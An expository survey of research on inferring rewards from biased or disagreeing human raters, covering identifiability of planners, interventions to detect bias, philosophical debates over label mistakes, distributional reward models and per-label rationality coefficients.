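Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. Consistency alone is not enough, because an agent that seeks the lowest reward in every task is also consistent. They therefore added one of two assumptions. The first was that the agent is close to optimal, so they trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner before fitting it to the agent. The second was that the learner knows the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks and can use those tasks to learn how the agent plans.

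They scored each method by how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

| What the learner assumed | Average score over twelve agents |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| It plans the same way in every task | 2.6% |
| It plans the same way in every task and is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| It plans the same way in every task, and most rewards are known | 89.5% |

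The method that scored 2.6% was the best at predicting behaviour on new maps with the same rewards, beating every other method for all six noise-free agents. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that also assumed near-optimality. The learner therefore predicted behaviour well using almost worthless rewards, which the theorem had shown was possible.

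Learning the planner also reduced precision. For the optimal agent, an exact planning formula scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. The exact formula even beat the learned planners on the five noise-free biased agents, although it did not model their biases. But it failed badly on some of the noisy agents, scoring only 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal one. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need a middle ground between complete flexibility and models of known biases. They expected better networks to reduce the loss of precision, but those networks would still need the extra assumptions.

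All of these agents were simulated. With human raters, the tasks with known rewards could be comparisons where developers know which answer is better, such as sums that software can check. If a rater often picks a confident wrong answer there, the learner could estimate how strongly confidence attracts her and correct for it in other comparisons. This assumes that confidence attracts her just as strongly when she judges legal advice or a letter of condolence. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

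In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a richer assumption called resource rationality, under which people make good use of their limited time and attention. A rater with two minutes to judge a page of tax advice may rely on its tone because checking every claim would take an hour. Resource rationality makes the reversed planner implausible, since finding the worst answer takes as much effort as finding the best one.

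Resource rationality doesn't by itself separate a rater who enjoys a confident tone from one who uses it as a shortcut to accuracy, because both are behaving sensibly. But extra time should affect them differently, since the second rater could use it to check the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore give more weight to choices people make after longer thought, and they suggest that resource rationality may avoid the problem with simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the related idea that biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

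### Testing a bias by intervening

Giving a rater more time is a simple intervention. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when an intervention can reveal a bias that observation alone cannot. In its setup, a user repeatedly chooses between several options, each with a fixed probability of success that she doesn't know. She keeps a running estimate of each probability and usually picks the option with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries others. An AI observer sees her choices but not whether they succeeded.

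In the simplest kind of bias, she misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. She sees a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Biechy and colleagues proved that she acts exactly like an unbiased user in a world where the options really succeed at the rates ν. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick any given option. If they pick the same option, they are equally likely to record a success. Their beliefs therefore have the same probability distribution in the next round. The same argument applies to every later round, so the observer learns nothing about her bias from any number of choices.

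For example, if u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. In simulations, programs trained to tell the two users apart were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

The distortion can even reverse her preferences. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, better options look worse to her, and she tends to settle on the worst one. The observer cannot distinguish her from a sensible person in a world where that option is the best. In a further simulation, an observer who could also see the real outcomes did much better. Developers sometimes have this information, for instance when they can check whether the program a user chose ran.

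With confirmation bias, the more a user trusts an option, the more likely she is to see its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues proved that such a user can keep choosing an inferior option forever, and that an observer can sometimes detect this bias by making the option she trusts fail many times in a row.

| Kind of bias | Watching her choices | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distortion | Proved useless | Proved useless if she never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0); otherwise the size of the effect is unknown |
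| Confirmation bias | Open question | Proved to work if the bias is strong and she already trusts the option |

Suppose a user begins as if she had seen an option succeed five times and fail once, so she estimates its success rate at 83%. The observer then forces 16 failures. If she is unbiased, she counts five successes in 22 trials and lowers her estimate to 23%. If she sees every failure as a success, she counts 21 in 22 and raises it to 95%. The unbiased user therefore switches to something else, while the biased user keeps choosing the same option.

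In this example, the proof guarantees an error rate of at most 10% after 260 forced failures, though 16 were enough in simulations. But the bias was extreme, with the user at first noticing only about one real failure in 3,600. When she noticed one in nine, the test still worked in simulations but took about 24 forced failures.

None of these experiments involved human participants. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, simulated the user and reported up to 35% of failures as successes when its past record made it confident. This suggests that the language models now used to label preference data may make similar errors, but it provides little evidence about human raters.

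Biechy and colleagues do not recommend using forced failures on real users. They think 16 in a row would make many people give up, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They would test people only with their consent, in low-stakes settings, and with true counter-evidence. A test for raters could point out checkable errors in confident answers and measure whether the raters then trust a confident tone less.

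A rater's reaction would still need interpretation, because the guarantee compares two fully specified kinds of user who both want the option that succeeds most often. Someone who simply enjoys a confident tone would keep choosing it after every correction, and the test would misclassify her as biased.

### A label that might be a mistake

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that twelve literary agents have rejected her novel, and asks whether to keep submitting it. One reply warmly urges her to carry on. The other says her chances look poor and suggests rewriting the opening chapters. Neither contains a factual error. A rater picks the warm reply one evening, then sees the same pair the next morning and picks the frank one. Was the evening label a mistake?

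Many behavioural economists would ask what the rater would choose on reflection. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. If she would have picked the frank reply under these conditions, the evening label is an error, and developers should change it.

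This view is appealing because it corrects the rater by her own standards. It gets some support from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defines a preference as a judgement that takes account of everything a person considers relevant, because a judgement can be mistaken. If the rater believes that an aspiring novelist needs candour above all, but overlooked this because she was tired, it seems reasonable to say that she got the evening label wrong.

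Economists have also proposed corrections of this kind for medical decisions. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. They would fit prospect theory to the answers, remove the loss aversion and the distorted probabilities, and use the remaining utilities to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. A reward learner that models a biased planner does much the same thing. Both methods must assume that loss aversion is a bias and not part of what the person wants.

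Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject that assumption. They argue that the reflective view pictures a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would appear if one could remove the shell. Supporters of this view never explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

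To test the idea, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a memory containing every published fact. In other respects he is like an ordinary man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake when it is prominent on a cafeteria counter. Nothing in this description implies that SuperReasoner would be unaffected by the cake's position. He has made no error about the cake that better reasoning could correct.

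Infante and colleagues also point out that an inconsistency doesn't reveal which choice is wrong. In one experiment, students who had received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to defend both figures, but equally hard to say which is wrong. In another experiment, closer to the rater's situation, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. This doesn't show that the unhealthy choice was a mistake.

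On this view, the rater may have made no mistake in either session. Even if she concentrated perfectly and knew everything about the book trade, she would still have to decide how much kindness is worth compared with candour, and her mood might affect that decision. If she constructs her preference when someone asks, then she also constructed the preference behind her morning choice.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, people who overpay have presumably chosen badly. A rater would make a similar mistake if she chose the warm reply because she believed a false statement in it about how agents work. Objections like theirs therefore still allow a large class of labels to be corrected, but not the one about the novelist.

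*The econ within or the econ above* defends the reflective view differently, arguing that it needs no inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on the quality of her reasoning. The rater's two labels do not fit together, but giving up either one would restore coherence equally well.

### Throwing out choices made in poor conditions

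The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a rule for ranking options without reconstructing anyone's hidden preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the rule first discards choices made in conditions that impaired a person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she intended. It then ranks one option above another only where the remaining choices agree.

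The verdict on the novelist's question depends on facts that preference datasets often lack. If the rater had been working for nine hours when she gave the evening label, and clicked after four seconds, developers could discard that label and keep the morning one. If she had read both replies carefully each time, they would keep both labels and treat the pair as having no correct answer. A reward model trained under this rule would have fewer labels to learn from, but all of them would be choices that raters actually made.

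It is hard to decide which conditions count as poor. Four seconds is too short to read two replies, so few people would object to discarding a label made that quickly. A sad mood is harder to classify, because it may distract the annotator or may help her imagine how the novelist feels. Deciding whether it is an impairment means making another normative assumption.

### Judging by a standard instead

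Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow the standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this argument to preference data by treating a comparison as a judgement about which output better meets certain criteria in a particular context, not as a record of what the rater or the user truly prefers.

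The question about the novelist then becomes which reply a good writing adviser would give. The rater's own taste matters only as evidence about the answer, and even a stable preference for warm replies could be a mistake. If the agreed standard forbids advisers to encourage false hope, the evening label probably violates it.

Their account of how people decide can help locate the mistake. They divide a decision into three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate values, such as kindness and honesty, weighs these values against one another where she can, and acts on the result. The rater could have misjudged how honest the warm reply was, which is an error of evaluation, or clicked the wrong button, which is an error in acting. But if she evaluated both replies correctly and gave kindness more weight in the evening, it is much less clear that anything went wrong.

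Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also believe that some values have no common measure, so a person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. An agreed standard could also fail to specify how to weigh kindness against honesty. A reward model cannot represent this because it must give each reply a number.

### Who is entitled to overrule a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether a label is wrong depends on why developers asked for it. Raters may serve as an extension of the designers, as a source of evidence, or as an authority in their own right.

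| The rater's role | When the evening label would be an error |
|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | If the designers would have picked the frank reply |
| Evidence about a fact | If the frank reply was in fact better by the standard in question |
| Evidence about a community's views | If she was asked what most people would prefer and guessed wrong |
| Authority | Not merely because the designers disagree with it |

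Coyne finds all three roles in published work. In Coyne's reading, Ouyang and colleagues used InstructGPT's raters as an extension of themselves, since they selected people partly for agreeing with the researchers' judgements. This let them overrule any label they disliked. For its HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne interprets this as treating raters as evidence, which gives designers a reason to take a label seriously even when they disagree with it.

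In Coyne's view, a single rater has no authority, but a random and representative group might, if the designers also agree to be bound by its decisions. Like those of a small legislature, the group's decisions would count because of who its members are. Developers who wanted an answer with this authority would have to put the novelist's question to the whole group, and it would matter little if one member changed their mind overnight.

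The raters' role also affects which quality checks make sense. Agreement between raters is a useful check if they are all trying to match the designers' judgments or report the same fact, but a poor one if they are supposed to represent a population that disagrees, because removing outliers removes some of the views they were hired to represent.

Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that a rater may not know whether to apply company policy, her own values or her community's. The rater might have asked in the evening which reply she would want to receive, and in the morning which one the company would want to send. Her labels would then conflict even though she had answered each question correctly.

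Coyne recommends splitting judgements into separate parts and using the role that suits each. Designers can reasonably decide on a chatbot's tone, since no fact settles it and the product is theirs. Questions about accuracy call for evidence from people who know the subject, and politically divisive questions call for a representative group. In the novelist's case, the designers could decide how warm the reply should be, and people who know publishing could judge whether it is realistic about her chances. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh warmth against realism, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of whether to leave the decision to the designers, look for evidence or ask a representative group.

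## Estimating a distribution of utilities to detect hidden context

Researchers have to detect a disagreement between raters before they can decide whether it is a mistake. Such disagreements are often not visible in preference datasets because most pairs have only one label. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to find them. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the text affected raters' choices.

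### A spread for every answer

The method compares how often an answer wins against different answers. An answer that every rater finds middling loses to good answers and beats bad ones, while an answer that half of raters love and half hate wins about half of its comparisons against either. Both can have the same Borda count, in which case a standard reward model gives them the same score. A model that assigns more than one number to each answer can distinguish them.

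Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean m(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and treats the utility of answer a as a draw from a normal distribution with those values. When a rater picks a over b, the loss is

−log Φ([m(a) − m(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

This is the Thurstone model, except that the spread can differ from one answer to the next.

The categorical version doesn't assume a bell shape. It uses ten evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 1 and outputs a probability for each. If Pₐ(i) is the probability that answer a has the i-th utility, the loss is

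−log Σᵢ Σⱼ Pₐ(i) × P_b(j) × w(i,j)

where w(i,j) is 1 if i is greater than j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if i is smaller. Suppose the model puts half of a's probability on the lowest utility and half on the highest, and is certain that b has the fifth. It then gives a a 50% chance of winning, so the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the rater picks.

The spread is meant to capture variation between contexts, not a shortage of labels, so it remains even with unlimited data. To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

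r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

An r² of 1 means the visible text explains all the variation in utility, and 1 − r² is the share due to hidden context.

### The synthetic test by hand

In the earlier simulation, an answer a below 0.8 has utility a. An answer of 0.8 or more has utility 2a or 0 with equal probability, so the average utility of every answer is a. A single draw of the hidden variable determines whether the answers of 0.8 or more all have utility 2a or all have utility 0.

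An answer below 0.8 beats everything below it, which is a share a of all answers. It also beats the top fifth of answers half the time, when they are worth 0, which adds 0.2 × ½. Its Borda count is

a + 0.1

An answer at 0.8 or above beats everything below it when it is worth 2a. When it is worth 0, it loses to the ordinary answers and ties with the rest of the top fifth, for a score of 0.1. Its Borda count is the average of the two cases:

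½ × a + ½ × 0.1 = a/2 + 0.05

The Borda count therefore rises to 0.89 at a = 0.79, drops to 0.45 at a = 0.8, and then rises only to 0.55 at a = 1, the same as for the answer at a = 0.45.

The answer at 0.45 always beats the one at 0.3 and always loses to the one at 0.6, while the answer at 1 beats each of them half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their distributional models assigned high variance to the answers above 0.8, which are the only ones the hidden variable affects. With the true means and variances, r² is 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.163), or 0.34, so the hidden variable accounts for about two thirds of the variation in utility even though it affects only a fifth of the answers.

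A model can correctly detect that an answer's utility has high variance and still misestimate its mean. The answer at 0.9 has a true mean of 0.9 and a true standard deviation of 0.9. If its utility were normally distributed with those values, it would beat an answer worth 0.1 in 81% of comparisons, but it actually wins 50%. To predict 50% against every ordinary answer, the model has to fit a normal distribution so wide that its mean hardly affects the prediction.

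The categorical version can match the 50% win rate by putting half the probability at each end of the utility range. It still fits comparisons between two of the top answers poorly. The higher-numbered answer wins 75% of these comparisons because a single draw determines both utilities, but the loss assumes separate draws, which would give 62.5%.

### Choosing by a low quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers read the answers with high variance and look for the cause. They also suggest scoring answers by a low quantile of the distribution in place of the mean. They used the 1% quantile, the value that the utility falls below 1% of the time. For a normal distribution this is

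m(a) − 2.33 × s(a)

In the synthetic test, the true 1% quantile is 0 for every answer at or above 0.8. A cautious system would pick an answer just below 0.8, as a standard system does, and give up a fifth of the average utility available at a = 1.

Whether caution helps depends on what the hidden variable is. In the earlier example of a technical question, the best answer had a latent utility of 1.0, and raters' errors about it had a standard deviation of 3. The other two answers had utilities of 0.9 and 0, and raters' errors about them had a standard deviation of 0.1. A standard reward model ranks the best answer second. The errors have the form that the mean-and-variance version assumes, so with comparisons against enough other answers, it would estimate the highest mean for the best answer. But the 1% quantiles of the three answers are −6.0, 0.7 and −0.2, so the cautious rule ranks the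 best answer last, below the one with a utility of 0.

If we reverse the signs of the latent utilities, so that the first answer has a well-hidden flaw, the cautious rule still ranks that answer last, which is now correct.

### The 2023 language-model experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried the method on HH-RLHF, where the hidden variable is whether a label reflects helpfulness or harmlessness. The two halves of the original dataset used very different prompts, so a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the original objective, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.

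They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and computed r² for each part of the data.

| Labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, since r² was lowest for the combined labels. The absolute values are much less informative, because an r² of 0.53 corresponds to a single objective in one version and a mixture of two in the other. The researchers trained the categorical version with a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which may explain part of the difference between the versions.

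In a second test, the reward models scored 187 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model agreed with raters about which of two answers to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Scored the unsafe response higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
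| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When scored by their means, both distributional models preferred the unsafe response more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from scoring by the low quantile, because an unsafe response can be good by one objective and terrible by the other, which gives it a high variance. The drop from 25.1% to 13.4% (47 pairs to 25) is probably too large to be chance. The mean-and-variance model's smaller drop, to 20.3% (38 pairs), could easily be chance.

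The hidden context in this experiment was the labelling objective, not irrationality. The researchers deliberately included it in the data, and it pulled the labels in opposite directions. A rater's fatigue or inattention would probably leave a much weaker pattern, and the experiment provides no evidence that the method would detect it.

Estimating a distribution of utilities would not reveal a bias that all raters share. If a confident tone adds 1.5 to every rater's judgement of an answer, the answer's estimated mean and low quantile both rise by 1.5, while its variance stays the same. The cautious rule therefore rewards the tone as much as the standard model does.

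### What pairs of choices leave open

The synthetic test compared every answer with many others. In most preference datasets, a prompt has two answers and one comparison, so the model has to estimate the spread from similar answers to other prompts. One comparison doesn't determine the means and standard deviations of the two utilities, even if its win rate is known exactly. Suppose raters pick a over b 76% of the time. The gap in means could be 1, with both standard deviations equal to 1. It could also be 1.58, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and either answer could have the larger one. Ranking by a low quantile would put a first if b has the larger standard deviation, and b first if a does.

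When the choices don't determine an answer's average utility, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. In the proof that comparisons do not determine average utility, answer a is always worth 0, b is worth 3 or −1 with equal chance, and raters split evenly. The mean-and-variance version assumes a normal distribution, whose mean and median are equal, so it estimates from the even split that a and b have equal means, even though the true average for b is 1.

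Assuming separate draws can also make the model underestimate the spread of utilities. If a mood raises or lowers a rater's view of both answers together, most of its effect cancels when she compares them. Two answers whose utilities have standard deviations of 2 and a correlation of 0.75 produce the same choices as two independent answers with standard deviations of 1, so the model would estimate half the true spread. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that for three or more options with normally distributed utilities, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise choices. They also proved that asking people to pick the best of three options removes the ambiguity, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit for the utility scale.

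*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler ambiguity. The choice probabilities stay the same if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same constant is added to every mean. In principle this is harmless, since neither change affects r² or the ranking by low quantile. In practice, the means and standard deviations of an ordinary mean-and-variance model were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information.

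Their remedy is to ask whether each answer's quality exceeds two fixed thresholds, t₁ and t₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that match the two probabilities, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% put it above 0 and 50% still put it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

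In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the thresholds raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%. But other AI models generated the threshold labels, one per answer. These labels add quality ratings from a stronger model, which could explain the gain, and they contain no information about how much people's opinions vary.

### Tests on real disagreement

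Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested the 2023 method on naturally occurring disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They tested whether a reward model could identify these pairs from the text alone, and scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed. Guessing scores 0.5.

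| Reward model | Finds split pairs: MultiPref | Finds split pairs: HelpSteer2 | Predicts raters' choices: MultiPref | Predicts raters' choices: HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean-and-variance, 2023 loss | 0.55 | 0.57 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, new loss | 0.62 | 0.58 | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The 2023 loss was little better than guessing at finding split pairs and much worse than the Bradley–Terry model at predicting choices. Zhang and colleagues' new loss uses how strongly each rater preferred an answer. A gap of less than 0.5 between two utilities counts as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These fixed cut-offs set the scale of the spread. The loss also allows the judgements of two answers to be correlated, with a stronger correlation if many raters called them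 a tie. Even so, its score of 0.62 means that it detects split pairs only weakly.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) removed the assumption about shape. Its model starts from random numbers and refines them step by step, guided by the text, into a set of scores. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores, which can cluster in several places. Separate clusters were more common when people disagreed about an answer's helpfulness, but they also appeared when people nearly agreed. They occurred in 63.2% of the model's distributions for answers that had received both low and high ratings, and in 37.6% for answers whose ratings differed by at most one point on a five-point scale.

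In this work, scoring answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, instead of by the mean alone, improved the choice of the best answer by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Declining to judge the most uncertain 30% of cases helped more, raising accuracy on one benchmark by 4.6 to 7.3 points. The spread may therefore be more useful to a system that can pass uncertain cases to a person than to one that must always choose.

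### Separating disagreement from error

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the splits came from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. They read samples of split pairs and recorded likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. They recorded differences in length for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the AI's answer for 14% and 24%. But they classified the answers without asking the raters for their reasons, so a rater who picks the longer answer because she wants detail and one who picks it because length looks like effort would both count as having a taste for length.

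Data from Wang and colleagues suggest that rater error has a larger role. In HelpSteer2, raters' helpfulness scores differed by at least two points for 43.5% of answers, and their correctness scores differed by that much for 42.0%. Taste should affect correctness scores much less than helpfulness scores. Some raters may have been stricter than others about small mistakes, but many of the disagreements about correctness probably arose because some raters missed an error that others noticed.

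Some models of disagreement assume a hidden true label and treat disagreement as noise around it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this work, contrasts them with models that treat disagreement as systematic variation in how people label. Recent reward models distinguish error from disagreement in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that cannot be tested from the choices.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses several choices by the same person. It assumes that each type of person has its own reward function and that choices within a type follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Anything consistent across a person's choices therefore counts as her preference, and the rest counts as random error. This can distinguish carelessness from a minority view, but it also classifies a steady bias as a preference. For example, if a confident tone always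 misleads a rater, the method will treat her as valuing confidence.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds a grade of good, normal or bad to each answer. If the chosen answer has a lower grade than the rejected one, the researchers treat the label as an error and discard it. If two raters choose the same answer but grade the gap differently, the model represents their disagreement as spread. Fewer than 0.1% of the labels counted as errors. That figure is weak evidence of how often raters make mistakes, because GPT-4o supplied the grades for the general data, and a rater who overlooks a flaw would both choose the flawed answer and grade it highly.

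Other methods treat nearly all conflict as error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. Raters agree on such judgements about 63% of the time. If every disagreement came from error, and all raters erred at the same constant rate, 63% agreement would imply that only about 24% of labels were wrong. The 39% estimate therefore seems likely to include some legitimate minority choices.

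*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each rater k a trust value, αₖ, and sets

P(rater k picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αₖ[r(a) − r(b)]))

A trust value near 0 describes someone who clicks at random, and a negative value describes someone who reliably picks the worse answer. The method can still use that person's labels by reversing them. But reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If two groups of raters consistently make opposite choices, the formula alone is not enough to tell which group to trust, or whether the groups want different things.

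## Correcting labels and changing how raters are asked

When the choices alone do not show which labels to trust, researchers need another source of information. Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate from each comparison how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced the choice. Others change what raters see or which question they answer.

### A separate β for every label

Call the AI judge's estimate D, a number from 0 to 1. Each label then gets its own rationality coefficient,

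β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which makes the formula close to a switch. A label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

D describes the answer the rater chose, not the question. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. A rater who makes this mistake should get a low β, but one who avoids it should keep a high β, because their label is informative on a question most others get wrong.

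Horter and colleagues wrote the labels for their experiments themselves instead of collecting them from raters. They used two existing sets of test questions: BRU, with 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias, with about 30,000 cases on 30 biases, of which they left out stereotyping. They reduced each question to the correct answer and the answer the bias would suggest, then wrote three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B.

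| Training | Correct answers, BRU | Correct answers, CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 42.4% |
| β = 1 for every label | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| β adjusted for each label | 49.2% | 67.6% |

The method prevented the collapse in the second row. However, the BRU test had 21 questions with two options each, so 49.2% is about chance. The CogBias result is much stronger. The score rose to 82.7% with equal numbers of correct and biased labels, and fell to 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% at the usual ratio.

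Horter and colleagues also tested variants on BRU. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the model scored 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. It scored 50.2% when this was combined with D and 54.6% with D alone. The same D-only formula scored 49.2% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points on 21 questions mean little.

### How far a low β can go

Lowering β weakens a wrong label but cannot reverse it. Take one question from these datasets and let x be the correct answer's score minus the biased answer's. Correct labels have coefficient β₁ and biased labels β₂. With σ for the logistic function, the loss for the four labels is

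L(x) = −log σ(β₁x) − 3 log σ(−β₂x)

and its slope is

L′(x) = −β₁ σ(−β₁x) + 3β₂ σ(β₂x)

At x = 0 both logistic terms equal one half, so the slope there is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. The slope only increases with x, so the minimum lies at a positive x exactly when the slope at zero is negative. The fit therefore favours the correct answer only if

β₁ > 3β₂

Suppose the judge scores each choice separately and gives the correct one a D close to 0, so β₁ is almost exactly 1. With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, the result depends on the biased choice's D as follows.

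| D of the biased choice | β₂ | Fitted gap in favour of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.82 | −1.03 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.58 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 | +0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | +2.5 |

In all four rows, the judge rates the biased choice as much more suspect than the correct one, but in the first two the reward model still learns to prefer the biased answer. It switches to preferring the correct answer at a D of about 0.42.

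On CogBias the judge compared the two answers directly, so its two scores added up to 1. Scores of 0.52 for the biased answer and 0.48 for the correct one are then just enough to satisfy the condition. The outcome for each question therefore depends on which way the judge leans, however slightly, so the results should be nearly all or nothing, and they were. For the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was over 85% accurate, the trained model's score was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the score was at most one point higher.

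Real biases may be easier to outweigh than these constructed ones. In the earlier example of an overvalued confident answer, 62% of raters chose the worse answer, so β₁ would only have to be about 1.65 times β₂. But most preference datasets have one label per pair. If that label is wrong, the loss for the pair keeps falling as the worse answer's score rises, for any positive β. A low β makes the reward model learn the mistake more slowly, but any correction has to come from similar pairs where someone chose the better answer. Reversing the label would require a negative coefficient, similar to the negative trust values that one method fits to whole raters.

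The derivation also explains why no fixed β helped. If every label has the same β, the best fit is x = −log(3)/β, which is −1.1 at β = 1 and −11 at β = 0.1. Treating everyone as less rational makes the inferred gap larger, because a three-to-one majority among very erratic raters would suggest a big difference in quality.

Earlier researchers varied β in coarser ways. Horter and colleagues report that some fitted different values for comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, some for raters with different expertise, and some for comparisons that seemed difficult based on clicks or time spent. These methods can work when the good labels come from different people or settings than the bad ones. If one specialist chooses correctly and three novices do not, fitting a β for each rater can separate the correct label from the wrong ones. If the same rater produces all four labels, the labels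 share one β and the three wrong ones outweigh the correct one.

### Mistakes the judge makes

Horter and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking as the judge on BRU, where it identified the more biased answer 98.0% of the time. On CogBias they used a version of Mistral-7B, which reached 82.2% only after a correction. Its scores systematically pointed to the wrong answer for some kinds of bias, so they used 20 examples of each kind, with known answers, to find which kinds needed their scores reversed. To apply this correction to ordinary preference data, developers would have to know which kind of bias each comparison involved.

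They also checked how much error the method tolerates by adding random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%. The average gain in β on pairs the judge got right was still 1.12 times the average loss on the others. They did not retrain a model on the noisy scores, and the calculation doesn't count how many questions cross the threshold. A judge's mistakes also tend to be biased in one direction, which is a worse problem than random noise.

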